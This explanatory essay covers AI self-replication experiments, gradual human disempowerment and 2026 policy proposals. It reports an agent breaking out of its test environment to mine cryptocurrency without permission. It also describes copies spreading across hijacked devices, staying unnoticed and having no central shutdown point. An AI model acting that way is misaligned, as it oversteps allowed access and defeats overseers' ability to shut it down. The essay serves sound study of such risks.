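In a post of 12 October 2026, Anthropic argued that small models might soon spread across cheap internet-connected devices without using a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the supporting experiments. A model with 9 billion weights got AI software running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Another small model ran across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, but together they produced only 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

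In a simplified test network of eight simulated devices, the free model GLM-5.2 reached every device in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. None of the other free models in the test could complete the sequence without its help. Models small enough to run on cheap devices therefore cannot yet complete the sequence on their own.

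The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's estimate that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. According to Digital Trends, the number of copies would at first double about once a day. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company's prediction of "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control, which Anthropic said went beyond its experiments.

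Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a program that improvises and does not rely on a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider but said nobody knows how likely it is. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents the threat as less new than it seems. Computer viruses have spread without a central service for decades, but they could not work out how to run on an unfamiliar device.

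The experiments are good evidence that small models can do several of the steps, although the test network lacked some ordinary security measures. The predicted date is much less certain, because it depends on the assumption that past progress on separate tasks will continue and carry over to the whole sequence.

### Why dependence does not prevent evolution

A biological virus depends on its host even more than an AI agent depends on people, because it relies on a cell to make its proteins and supply its energy. Viruses still meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Influenza viruses change so quickly that health authorities review the strains in the vaccine every year.

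Dependence on a host can affect how a lineage evolves. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus to reduce rabbit numbers. The original strain killed almost every rabbit it infected. Within a few years, somewhat milder strains had become more common, because infected rabbits lived longer and mosquitoes had more time to carry the virus to others. These strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected, since the virus's need for living rabbits favoured mildness only as far as it helped the virus spread. An AI lineage on hijacked computers might likewise do better by using little of their capacity, so that the owners would not notice it.

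People have also long copied tools that cannot copy themselves. alexwasburne's *A Biologist’s Guide to Self-Replicating AI* gives the example of the obsidian blade, whose descendants include swords, scalpels and butter knives. Such tools spread because people found them useful, whereas a virus spreads whether or not its host benefits. Commercial AI models are like the blade because companies choose which ones to copy. An agent that spread through hijacked devices would be like the virus. It would still need people to make the devices and keep them running, but it would not need their approval to spread.

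Such an agent could evolve without changing its weights, through the notes that copies leave for their successors. Revising notes takes very little storage and computing.

### What money and computing power limit

A dependent lineage can evolve, but what it can get from its hosts limits its numbers and abilities. An H200, the data-centre chip in Hintze's teaching experiment, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a model that takes up more than a terabyte needs at least eight of them. Renting a chip in that experiment cost roughly $50 to $100 a day, so eight would cost $400 to $800 a day, or about $150,000 to $290,000 a year. Many agents can share one server, which makes each agent much cheaper, but a lineage with no income could not rent a server for long.

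Companies pay for the computing power their AI systems use with money from sales and investment. An independent agent would have to earn money, steal it or use someone else's computers. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. An agent that stole computing power would avoid paying for it, but the heavy load might alert the owner.

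Training a better successor takes far more computing than running a model. People supply that computing, although they now do less of the other work. Fortune (2026) reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In a list of concerns about the company, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks.

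In the same month, Anthropic said AI could soon design, build and train its successors without people, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). By the autumn it was telling prospective investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold it had set for AI dramatically accelerating progress, Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, also notes that some sceptics attribute much of Anthropic's progress to its rapidly growing spending on computing.

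Automating AI research would not remove the need for computing power. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, progress would depend almost entirely on how much of it was available, while engineers moved into oversight and checking, according to Tom's Hardware. The critic's list also includes Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals and its in-house chip design team. A lineage that had escaped its owners could not match these resources. With one good server, it could fine-tune a model or improve its code, but it would struggle to train a large new model, even by Hintze's method of teaching a child model from its parent's output.

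### What chips, power and repair limit

AI can speed up chip design, which is mostly done on computers, but making chips requires a factory that costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML, which relies on thousands of suppliers. To make chips without human help, an AI lineage would have to replace much of this supply chain, including its miners, chemical plants and transport companies.

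Until then, the number of existing computers limits how many copies can run. A population that doubled every day would grow from one copy to about a million in 20 days. If each copy needed 15 television boxes, as in Anthropic's experiment, a million copies would occupy 15 million boxes. The next doubling would need 15 million more, so the population would soon have to break into better-protected machines to keep doubling daily.

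Electricity is another limit. A server with eight data-centre chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight average American homes. A million such servers would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, before counting the power for cooling. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and a site with 500 megawatts could supply at most 50,000 of these servers. A site that uses as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide, so power consumption can reveal where the largest systems run. However, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that this infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor or enforce.

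Losing human repair would affect AI systems more slowly. Lo and Zhao represent a lineage's ability to repair itself with one number, but software is much easier for an AI system to repair than hardware. An agent can reinstall a damaged program or restore weights from a backup, while a failed chip, pump or electrical transformer needs a technician. If 5 percent of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years. The cooling and power equipment would probably fail much sooner, and a single fault there could stop the whole site.

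An operator can cut off an AI system in seconds by switching off its server, and a company can close an account in minutes, but withholding new chips takes years to have much effect. The fast methods work only if people know which machines or accounts to shut down. A company knows where its own models run, but Anthropic has warned that copies spread across hijacked devices would have no central point to shut off.

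## How people could lose control gradually

AI systems could depend on the staff who run chip factories and power stations and still leave most other people without work, income or political influence, because those staff are a small part of the population. This could happen if companies, governments and customers simply kept choosing machines wherever they were cheaper or better, without any system escaping or attacking anyone.

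### Machines as heirs to human culture

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Mind Children* (1988). Humans pass on culture as well as genes, but culture has always needed human bodies because only people could learn, use and teach it. Moravec expected culture to continue without human genes once machines could maintain, build and improve themselves.

Hans Moravec borrowed the idea of a "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first living things stored hereditary information in clay crystals. In Cairns-Smith's theory, organic molecules helped the crystals multiply, gradually took over storing the information, and made the clay unnecessary. In Moravec's version, human DNA plays the role of the clay. Nobody has confirmed the clay theory, but the comparison depends only on the idea that a replicator can help produce its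 own replacement.

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec described how people might lose out to companies run by robots. The companies would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would drive prices beyond what people could pay. He compared people to the native mammals of South America, many of which disappeared after a land bridge let in northern species. He simplified that history, since some southern predators had died out before their northern rivals arrived. Moravec also thought governments could delay the outcome, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the companies and supporting people on the products of robot labour.

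### What competition can remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined competition among minds that can be copied and edited. Some agents spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play. Others spend everything on multiplying, and so leave more copies. Technology and output could keep growing while everything that made life worthwhile disappeared. Bostrom also considered an outcome in which minds hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs until no conscious being is left.

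A small difference in spending is enough to shift most wealth to one group over time. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its income on things it enjoys and grows by 9 percent. After 100 years the second group holds about 29 percent of their combined wealth, and after 500 years about 1 percent. Yet it becomes about 5,500 times as rich in the first century alone. Its smaller share hurts it only if the two groups bid against each other for something in limited supply, such as land or energy.

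Bostrom argued that art and play might not be safe, even though people have kept them through a long evolutionary history. Some forms may have spread because they advertise health or intelligence, as a peacock's tail does, and machines that could inspect each other's abilities directly would not need to advertise them. He concluded that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which kinds of agent prosper.

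### Workers who can be copied

Since the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson has studied what would happen to wages if employers could copy workers. His main example is the emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular human brain, but the reasoning also applies to AI agents. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Hanson expects most of the population in such an economy to be short-lived copies of a few very productive individuals, with the copies working too fast for ordinary people to compete.

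Suppose 1,000 people do a certain job for $40 an hour, and that each time the number of workers quadruples, the value of one more hour of work halves. Software that does the job equally well costs $1.25 an hour to run. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit as long as the wage is above $1.25, so copies multiply until the wage falls to that level.

| Workers, including copies | Hourly wage | Yearly income for 2,000 hours |
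|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 | $80,000 |
| 4,000 | $20 | $40,000 |
| 16,000 | $10 | $20,000 |
| 25,000 | $8 | $16,000 |
| 1,024,000 | $1.25 | $2,500 |

The US poverty line for a person living alone is about $16,000 a year. The wage falls to that level when the workforce has grown 25-fold, and it keeps falling because copies are still very profitable. If better hardware later halves the cost of running a copy, the wage halves again. The industry is richer than ever because it now produces 32 times as much.

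Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee a wage that a person can live on. An employer who can run a copy of a machine for $1.25 an hour won't pay a person more for the same work. Wages hold up only if copies stay scarce, as Noah Smith expects, or if customers insist on a human being, as they may for nurses, priests and athletes.

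Rising wages in the next few years would not show whether people will keep control. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse before machines can do every task.

Hanson does not think that a world of copied workers would necessarily be bad. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees in a post reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged. He argues that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another would remove anything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. This version of Bostrom's fear is stronger than the original and probably goes too far, because friendship and curiosity can make workers more productive, though these traits would then survive only to the extent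 that they did so.

### Whether owning the machines would protect people

In the example, wages make up half of the industry's income. The other half goes to the owners of its equipment, land and patents, and the owners of the computers also collect rent on the copies. People own all of these things today, so Hanson expects them to live on very fast-growing investments instead of wages.

This would protect some people far better than others, because many own little beyond a home and a pension. Like the spenders in the example of the two groups, owners who live on their returns would also accumulate wealth more slowly than companies that reinvest everything. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical case from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which the landed aristocracy of England entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, though they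 kept their livelihoods.

Property rights also depend on courts and police to enforce them. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz raised the possibility that people could become too weak to preserve these rights. The value of owning capital therefore depends on whether the state still protects people who no longer do much of the state's work.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep the economy, culture and the state working for them. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long without failing. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

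About 60 percent of US income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies therefore mostly make what people want, and most people have money to spend because companies need their work. If AI systems did the work, spending power would shift to whoever owned or controlled them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford food, land or energy even though the economy is booming.

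Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology could harm its followers but could not outlast them all. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so an idea could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as a moody, sometimes manipulative character called Sydney. Their posts and the news stories about it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character spread partly because it is easy for models to reproduce.

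Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted a skilled workforce and a willing army had reasons to offer schools and political rights. Even dictators rely on police who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to an oil state, which can pay its supporters with oil income and give less attention to everyone else.

The evidence from oil states is mixed, and researchers still disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. But Norway has still needed its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army. A fully automated state would not need them for these things, and no such state has existed to study.

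### How a loss in one domain weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to keep another in check may move the problem instead of solving it. For instance, if markets stop paying people, voters can make the government tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. But citizens would then depend on the government's payments while the government no longer depended on their taxes, so it would have more leverage over them and less reason to listen to them.

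The loss could spread in steps.

1. Companies replace workers with AI systems, and young people stop training for jobs that machines may soon do.
2. Profits rise while wages shrink. Strikes and boycotts lose much of their force because companies have other workers and other customers.
3. Companies spend part of their profits on lobbying and on shaping opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.
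4. Governments collect more of their income from AI companies and use AI systems in offices, courts and police forces.
5. Citizens who want to reverse the change have less money, rely on AI systems for their news, and face a government that can manage without them.

The remedies can weaken one another too. A government that regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect its citizens also gains power over what they hear. A democracy that gives voters a more direct say is more exposed to whatever has shaped their opinions.

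People could lose control gradually even if no machine is misaligned. AI systems could stay domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, each doing exactly what its owner asks. Boudry also finds some reassurance in how rarely parasites wipe out their hosts. But parasites rarely do so because they need living hosts, as the myxoma virus needed rabbits, and the trouble in the gradual case begins when machines no longer need people.

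A better reply is that people can change institutions by law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Yet people who lose their jobs can still vote, and may use their votes to interrupt that progress. In many countries, retired people live well without working because the law gives them pensions and they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat such choices, since companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that do not. But rich countries have kept bans on child labour and rules on workplace safety for generations, despite rivals with lower costs. Workers won many of those rules when employers and armies needed them, which suggests that new protections will be easier to pass while people still have that leverage.

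### Whether replacement would be a loss

Some researchers welcome the prospect. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. He thought people should give the machines every advantage and withdraw once humans had nothing left to contribute. He believed little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about their makers, perhaps even how individual minds worked.

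Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humans instead of resisting it. He has since argued that this succession is inevitable because no single authority governs the world, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain the most resources and power.

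These four claims are predictions, and even if all of them were true, they would not make succession good. The weakest step is the inference that without a world government there is no control at all. Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons and phased out most chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without a world government.

The comparison with children also overlooks that ordinary succession is acceptable because parents choose to have children and usually die of old age. People displaced by machines might lose their livelihoods early, or never have the children they wanted, without having agreed to any of it. Moravec's argument does not show that the winning machines would deserve to win. On Bostrom's reasoning, competition would favour fast copying over whatever Moravec hoped machines would inherit. The successors might not even be conscious, an outcome that Bostrom later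 called a "Disneyland with no children".

Moravec and Sutton have a reasonable case against the view that only human lives can matter. If machines could be conscious and live well, their lives might be worth as much as ours. That is a reason to create such machines, but not to let them displace people. People could wait to learn more about machine consciousness before making a choice they cannot undo.

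### Proposals to restrict copying and self-improvement

Several proposals from 2026 would limit how AI systems reproduce or improve themselves. They do less about displacement by systems that people have approved.

| Proposal | Copying outside human control | AI building its own successors | Displacement by approved systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete central control of AI reproduction | Prevents it, if control works everywhere | Prevents it, if controllers refuse permission | No effect unless controllers limit the number of copies |
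| Ban on releasing self-replicating agents | Prevents legal releases, but not escapes or crimes | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on superintelligence | Little effect on existing models | Prevents the most advanced forms where the law applies | Could prevent much of it |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Little effect on existing models | Prevents it where the law applies | Delays it |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | No effect | Slows it | Delays it by months |

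The most sweeping proposal comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who recommend central control of AI reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control would have to be "absolute and complete". Anyone can already download and copy many models, so governments would have to end such releases and somehow track the copies already in circulation. Complete control would also give enormous power to whoever held it, the kind of shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Even with such control, a company could replace its whole workforce with a million authorised copies.

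A ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild is narrower and easier to write into law. Boudry endorses it, although he doubts that anyone could predict which kinds of feral AI would cause trouble, let alone block every way they could arise. The ban would give careful companies a clear rule and prosecutors a clear offence. It would not stop a criminal, a hostile government or an agent that copied itself against its developer's wishes.

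In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* calls "the corporate death penalty". Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Ro Khanna planned a separate bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). Neither bill is law, and President Trump said in September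 that his government would encourage superintelligence.

Of all the proposals, the superintelligence ban would do the most against gradual displacement, because it covers the abilities that let a copy replace a person. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. But the definition is so broad that it may cover products people already use, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

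The narrower ban is hard to define. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI has for years helped to build AI in small ways, such as writing code that filters data. Lawmakers would have to draw a line somewhere between that and Good's loop running with no human involvement or understanding. Casar says the bill would halt AI developing new AI "instead of humans". That wording might not cover a company that keeps a person in the process to approve work that nobody has understood.

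Amodei proposed that companies be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait. The delay would give people time to examine each model before it affected the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

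*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, all very uncertain, of the effects of these measures.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

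The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. A rule limited to "significantly" better models would do less, because a company could improve its models in many small steps. The group estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

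Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and then negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right about how many years are needed, no domestic waiting period would be long enough.

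Kulveit and colleagues propose measures aimed at approved systems. Governments could tax AI revenue and spend it on keeping people in important roles, require human oversight of critical decisions, and limit what AI systems may own. They could also track warning signs, such as the share of output that goes to AI systems, the share of popular culture that people still make, and how hard new laws are for people to understand. Kulveit and colleagues regard the limits mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from evading a rule when the activity it forbids is more valuable, and countries that adopted the limits might fall behind those that didn't.
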